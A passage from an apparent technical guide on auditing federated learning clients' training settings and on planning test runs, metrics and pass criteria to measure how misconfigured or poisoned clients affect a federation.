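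A proof about the result can still exclude a client whose training diverged, because its very high loss would fail PoCoFL's condition. In a test with poisoned models, enforcing the condition raised accuracy after 100 rounds from 33.1% to 49.4%. But a client that runs ten times the prescribed number of epochs usually fits its own data better than an honest client does, so it would pass more easily.

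Proofs can also make clipping possible under secure aggregation. George and colleagues list three systems, RoFL, ACORN and RiseFL, in which each client proves that the norm of its hidden update is within a set limit. This prevents a diverging client from ruining the model and takes much less work than proving every training step.

### Repeating a sample of the training

An auditor can instead repeat some of the training and compare the results. The client saves checkpoints as it trains and sends the server their hashes, along with a hash of its dataset. The auditor chooses a random part to check only after the server has these hashes, so the client cannot prepare for it. The auditor loads the last checkpoint before that part, repeats the steps with the prescribed settings and compares the outcome with the client's record. The record must also start at the global model, end at the uploaded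 model and contain the right number of steps.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit of this kind for outsourced fine-tuning. Each checkpoint stores the model's parameters, the optimiser's internal values, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data, because the parameters alone are not enough to resume training.

If the auditor checks each round with probability $a$ and a client uses wrong settings in $m$ rounds, the chance of catching it at least once is

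$$P = 1 - (1 - a)^m$$

If 5% of rounds are checked, a client that cheats in all 50 rounds is caught with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. If it cheats in only five of the 50 rounds, the probability falls to 23%. The table shows how the probability rises as more rounds are checked.

| Bad rounds out of 50 | 5% of rounds checked | 10% checked | 20% checked | 40% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
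| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% | 92% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Random audits therefore work best against settings that stay wrong, which includes most honest mistakes. They offer little protection against a learning rate that makes the model diverge in a single round, so the server still needs to clip updates. The calculation is also valid only if a check always detects wrong settings.

When the clients are phones, the same one may never return, but the operator can still find out whether some are manipulated. If 50 of the 500 phones in a round are manipulated and the auditor checks 25 at random, the chance of finding at least one manipulated phone is 93%.

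*SciCheck* (2026) tested this formula on training runs in which the trainer had skipped part of the work. With ten random checks per run, the formula predicts that at most 35% of runs pass when 10% of the segments are fake, and at most 3% pass when 30% are fake. The measured pass rates were 31% to 49% and 2% to 4%, respectively. The 49% rate came from a network where the random checks happened to miss the fake segments unusually often.

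An auditor can improve the odds of catching a bad step by checking suspicious steps more often. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps of a fine-tuning run by how unusual their loss changes and update norms were. The most unusual group contained 9 of the 15 steps with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. For the same 90% chance of selecting a bad step, targeted checks took 49% and 67% less time than purely random checks in two tests with wrong learning rates, but 38% more time for skipped updates. The researchers used their knowledge of the attacks to decide how many steps to check, so an operator may not get the same savings.

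An audit also fails if the auditor cannot reproduce an honest run. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) derives separate random seeds for each round, client and phase of training, but does not guarantee identical results on different platforms. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly by controlling the order of calculations. Without this control, the auditor has to accept small differences.

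Auditing a client's settings requires a much tighter threshold than checking that training took place. The loosest threshold in *SciCheck* accepted differences of up to 84% of the distance the model moved in the repeated segment. This catches training that never took place, where the difference is 100%, but a client that used half the prescribed learning rate would differ by only about 50% and would pass.

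The main difficulty is that the auditor needs the client's data, which federated learning is meant to keep private. The usual solution is to repeat the training in a trusted execution environment, preferably on the client's own premises, and release only the signed result. This needs suitable hardware, but only for the sampled rounds.

Zhang and Muhr calculate in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* that a small number of such tests is enough to keep economically self-interested clients honest. That argument does not hold for an attacker who has taken over someone else's client and loses nothing if that client is caught.

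### What correct settings do not guarantee

Evidence of correct training does not establish that the data are genuine. George and colleagues point out that a client's proof covers only the data it committed to, which may be fake or unrepresentative. They suggest that clients register their datasets when they join, which at least prevents later substitutions.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method for water systems in which each client proves, in 12 seconds, that a random sample of its sensor readings obeys physical rules. However, the proof does not show that the client used those readings to calculate its update.

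Verification also cannot show that the prescribed settings are good. If the operator broadcasts a learning rate that is too high, every client that applies it will pass the check. Verification also does not correct the extra influence that plain FedAvg gives to clients with more data.

Trusted hardware can be compromised. Attackers have extracted secrets from protected memory through side channels, which are indirect traces of a calculation, such as its timing. Guo and colleagues warn that someone who obtains the key to an attested connection could send any update and still appear trustworthy. Their design keeps the signing key in a separate security processor, but this requires changes to the manufacturer's firmware. The prototype they tested runs the signing software on the main processor, where some risk remains. Neither their system nor Sentinel fully protects against an attacker with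 physical access to the device.

Some clients will be unable to take part, so their data will be left out of training. Many older computers and simple sensors have no suitable protected area, and proving that a large model was trained as instructed requires processors that few hospitals own. *PPFL* makes training possible on phone-class hardware by training the model one layer at a time inside the protected area, but this changes the training procedure for the whole federation.

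An attacker can also exploit this requirement by manipulating a client's settings so that it cannot supply valid evidence. The client then drops out of training, and the model loses that client's data. If the operator needs the data, they can accept the client's updates without evidence, but with a stricter clipping limit, while someone corrects the settings.

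## Testing a federation before relying on it

Clipping limits and alarm thresholds depend on how wrong a client's settings can be before training suffers, and that margin differs between federations. An operator can measure it by deliberately misconfiguring one client in a simulated or isolated copy of the system rather than the live federation, where a single bad round can ruin the global model.

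### Copying the real system

A test copy of the federation should use the production model, data split, aggregation rule and training settings, because results often change with them. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* (Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 papers on attacks and found at least one unrealistic assumption or evaluation flaw in each. Some attacks worked only with special hyperparameters. Two that reconstruct clients' private data worked well only with batches of fewer than eight examples, and another needed a batch size of one. In 27 of the papers, the experiments had at most 100 clients, although most of the literature describes clients as individual users.

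Simple data can make a weak defence look strong. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) tested the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. About 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used only MNIST.

The training algorithm matters too. In their benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on the model were generally stronger when clients took one local step per round than when they trained for several local epochs. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, one of the strongest attacks left an average accuracy of 29.1% with one step and 54.8% with several epochs. There were exceptions, such as the ALIE attack on MNIST with similar data on every client, which left 88.7% with one step but 53.1% with several epochs. The two sets of runs also had different numbers of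 clients, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

Extra local steps make an excessive learning rate more dangerous, as the quadratic model showed. That benchmark is not evidence that more local steps protect against wrong settings, because its attackers constructed their updates directly.

An operator cannot extrapolate test results from one number of local epochs to another. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) introduced an attack called PoisonedFL in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They also varied the number of local epochs set for all clients from 1 to 10, and saw no consistent pattern in how well older attacks worked. With more epochs, one attack became stronger against Multi-Krum but weaker against the trimmed mean and norm clipping. The malicious clients fabricated their updates, so the experiment does not show what happens when a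 single client runs too many epochs.

### Setting the baseline

The baseline is a set of runs in which every client uses the correct settings. The operator should tune these settings separately for each aggregation rule, since Zhang and colleagues found that some defences needed a lower learning rate on non-IID data. A badly tuned baseline can hide the delay that a manipulated client causes.

Each run needs a random seed, a number that determines the initial model, the order of the data and which clients the server picks. Five seeds are a reasonable start. The operator should use the same five for the baseline and for every changed setting, then compare runs with the same seed. If a change has no effect, the chance that all five runs are slower than their baselines is 1 in 32. A plan with 36 such comparisons will therefore produce about one false result on average, so the operator should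 repeat any comparison that shows a small delay, using new seeds.

The target should be an accuracy that every baseline run reaches with some margin, such as two percentage points below the lowest final accuracy among them. The limit on rounds should be several times the number the baseline needs to reach that target. With a lower limit, a long delay cannot be told apart from a permanently worse model.

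### Finding the collapse point

Long delays may occur only at learning rates just below the one at which training collapses, so the operator has to find that threshold first. Using plain FedAvg and changing only one client, the operator doubles that client's learning rate until training fails, then tests the geometric mean of the highest rate that worked and the lowest that failed. Each further run halves the remaining interval on a logarithmic scale.

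In the quadratic example with ten clients and ten local steps, training works at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the honest rate and fails at 32 times. Four more runs narrow the collapse point to between 21.7 and 22.6 times. At 21.7 times, training takes 29 rounds instead of 7. In a real network, the collapse point can vary with the seed, so the operator should repeat the last few runs with a second seed.

### A plan of 195 runs

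The main test changes one client at a time. These 12 changes cover the range from no training to certain collapse:

| What changes | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Zero, a tenth of the honest rate, twice the honest rate, and 50%, 95% and 200% of the collapse point | 6 |
| Local epochs | 5 and 20 times the honest number | 2 |
| Batch size | One example, and all the client's data | 2 |
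| Two settings together | 95% of the collapse point with 5 times the epochs, and twice the honest rate with a batch size of one | 2 |

With three aggregation rules and five seeds, these make 12 × 3 × 5 = 180 runs. The baselines add 3 × 5 = 15. Suitable rules are plain FedAvg, FedAvg with clipping to the median norm, and the trimmed mean. Plain FedAvg is worth including even if the operator will not use it, because comparing the other two with it shows how much harm the defences prevent.

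Testing the changes in combination can reveal harm that testing each one alone would miss. In the quadratic example, a learning rate that only delayed training on its own made it diverge when the client also took five times as many steps.

### Varying the client's influence and data

The next stage takes the two most harmful changes and varies the client's weight, how often the server picks it and how unusual its data are. Two new values for each factor give 6 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 180 runs. These runs need 90 new baselines, because an honest client with more weight or more unusual data also affects training. Testing all 12 changes with every combination of three weights, three selection rates and three kinds of data would take 5,265 runs, including baselines.

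In a test, the server should pick clients as it does in production. Many attack studies instead put a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, show that this can be unrealistic. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round.

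A short test can also miss the manipulated client because the server selects clients at random. If the server picks a tenth of the clients per round, it has a 12% chance of never picking that client in 20 rounds. A run without the manipulated client is only another baseline, so the operator should record the rounds in which the client took part.

Xie and colleagues found that picking anywhere from 1% to 100% of clients per round made almost no difference to the attacks. But a sixth of all their clients were malicious, so the average malicious share of a round stayed the same. A single manipulated client, however, has more weight in a round when the server picks fewer others.

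How the experimenter divides the data can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Khan and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, in two ways. At the most uneven setting of each, accuracy was 84% and 86% without an attack, but 75% and 59% under the same attack. If the test copy cannot hold the real data, each simulated client should at least match a real one in amount of data and mix of classes.

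### Measuring false alarms

The operator should then run the detectors on honest clients that look suspicious. Four useful cases are a client that trains at half speed, one that loses a fifth of its uploads, one that has the only examples of a class, and one that has a tenth of the usual data. Testing each case with three rules and five seeds takes 60 runs.

Chen and colleagues simulate such differences together. They draw each client's computing speed and connection quality at random, let slow clients run fewer local epochs, and drop updates more often from clients with poor connections. This is closer to a real federation of phones, but testing each difference separately makes it easier to tell what caused an alarm.

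The operator should choose the alarm thresholds using different seeds from those used to measure false alarms, because a threshold chosen to suit five runs will look better on those runs than on later ones.

All stages together take about 530 runs. At two hours per run, eight machines would need less than six days. A small team could start with the collapse point and the 15 baselines, then move on to the most harmful changes.

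### What to report

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Rounds to target | The first round from which the model holds the target for five rounds |
| Time to target | The clock time up to that round |
| Final accuracy | The mean and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds, overall and for each class |
| Diverged runs | The share of runs in which training diverges |
| Detection rate | The share of runs in which the detector flags the manipulated client within a set number of rounds |
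| False alarms | The share of checks on honest clients that raise an alarm, and the number of honest clients wrongly excluded per run |
| Cost without an attack | The difference between each rule's baseline and plain FedAvg in rounds, time and accuracy |

Chen and colleagues recommend averaging accuracy over the last 10% of rounds because it can fluctuate strongly under attack, which makes the last round alone unreliable. However, this average doesn't show whether training was delayed. For example, one run could reach 85% accuracy in round 50 and another in round 150, and both may still finish at 88% in round 200.

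A detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate mean little without each other. When Khan and colleagues tested a detector called FLDetector on FEMNIST, a dataset of characters handwritten by many people, it raised no false alarms but missed every malicious client. Khan and colleagues also found that only 4% of the papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients, although an average can hide a client for which the model works badly.

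Defences add computing time. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rules such as the median, Krum and Bulyan took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, and a more elaborate defence called DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long. Plain averaging takes very little time, so even a 50-fold increase may be negligible within a full training round. The operator should therefore time the whole round.

### Reading the results

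The numbers in this sample table are invented. They assume ten hospitals, a target of 85%, a limit of 200 rounds and five runs per row. Rounds, minutes and accuracies are medians over the five runs, and a run that never reaches the target is counted as taking more than 200 rounds.

| Rule | Change to one client | Runs that reached the target | Diverged runs | Rounds to target | Minutes to target | Final accuracy | Accuracy on the rarest class |
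|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 88.0% | 74% |
| FedAvg | Rate at 95% of the collapse point | 3 | 1 | 150 | 150 | 85.6% | 68% |
| FedAvg | 20 times the epochs | 5 | 0 | 48 | 960 | 87.1% | 68% |
| Clipping | None | 5 | 0 | 52 | 52 | 87.8% | 72% |
| Clipping | Rate at 95% of the collapse point | 5 | 0 | 61 | 61 | 87.5% | 71% |
| Clipping | 20 times the epochs | 5 | 0 | 51 | 1,020 | 87.4% | 70% |
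| Trimmed mean | None | 5 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 87.2% | 41% |
| Trimmed mean | Rate at 95% of the collapse point | 5 | 0 | 57 | 57 | 87.1% | 41% |
| Trimmed mean | 20 times the epochs | 5 | 0 | 56 | 1,120 | 87.0% | 40% |

The second row shows why failed runs must stay in the results. Suppose three of the five runs reached the target after 110, 130 and 150 rounds, and the other two had not reached it by round 200. The average of the successful runs is 130, which ignores both failures. If only the fastest run had succeeded, that average would have been 110, so the change would have looked less harmful although more runs failed. Counting each failure as 200 rounds gives an average of 158, but this is still too low, because those runs might never reach the target. The median is 150 whatever happens after round 200. If three runs had failed, the operator could report only that the median was above 200.

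The operator should decide what counts as passing before seeing any results. For this federation, the criteria might be:

- Every run reaches the target and none diverges.
- The median rounds to target are at most 1.25 times those of honest FedAvg, and the median time is at most 1.5 times as long.
- Final accuracy is at most one percentage point below that of honest FedAvg, and no class loses more than five.
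- The detector flags every harmful change within ten rounds in at least four of five runs.
- No run wrongly excludes an honest client.

Plain FedAvg fails the first criterion. Clipping passes the first three when the learning rate is wrong, since it takes 61 rounds, or 1.22 times the baseline. It fails the time criterion when a client runs 20 times as many epochs, so the operator should add a deadline for uploads and repeat those runs. The trimmed mean resists the wrong learning rate best, but it fails even without an attack because accuracy on the rarest class falls from 74% to 41%. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 points, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

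The last two criteria depend on the detector's results. Suppose it flags both harmful changes in all five runs, but also excludes the honest hospital with the rare class in four of them. The federation would fail the test until the operator compares that hospital with its past behaviour or requires a manual check before exclusion.

Passing with five seeds is limited evidence that a setting is safe. If a setting made 45% of runs diverge, five runs would still all succeed about 5% of the time. To rule out a divergence rate of 5% with the same confidence, the operator would need 59 runs without a failure. That many runs is too many for all 12 changes but feasible for the one or two most dangerous ones.

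The final test measures recovery. The operator lets a manipulated client damage the global model, removes the client, restores a saved copy of the model and measures how long it takes to reach the target again. Khan and colleagues show why a complex recovery method should be compared with a simple one. In one test, FedRecover, which estimates most of the clients' updates from saved ones, recovered to about 76% accuracy. Restarting from scratch with the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of client training. Storing the updates from 1,000 rounds on MNIST also took about 200 GB.
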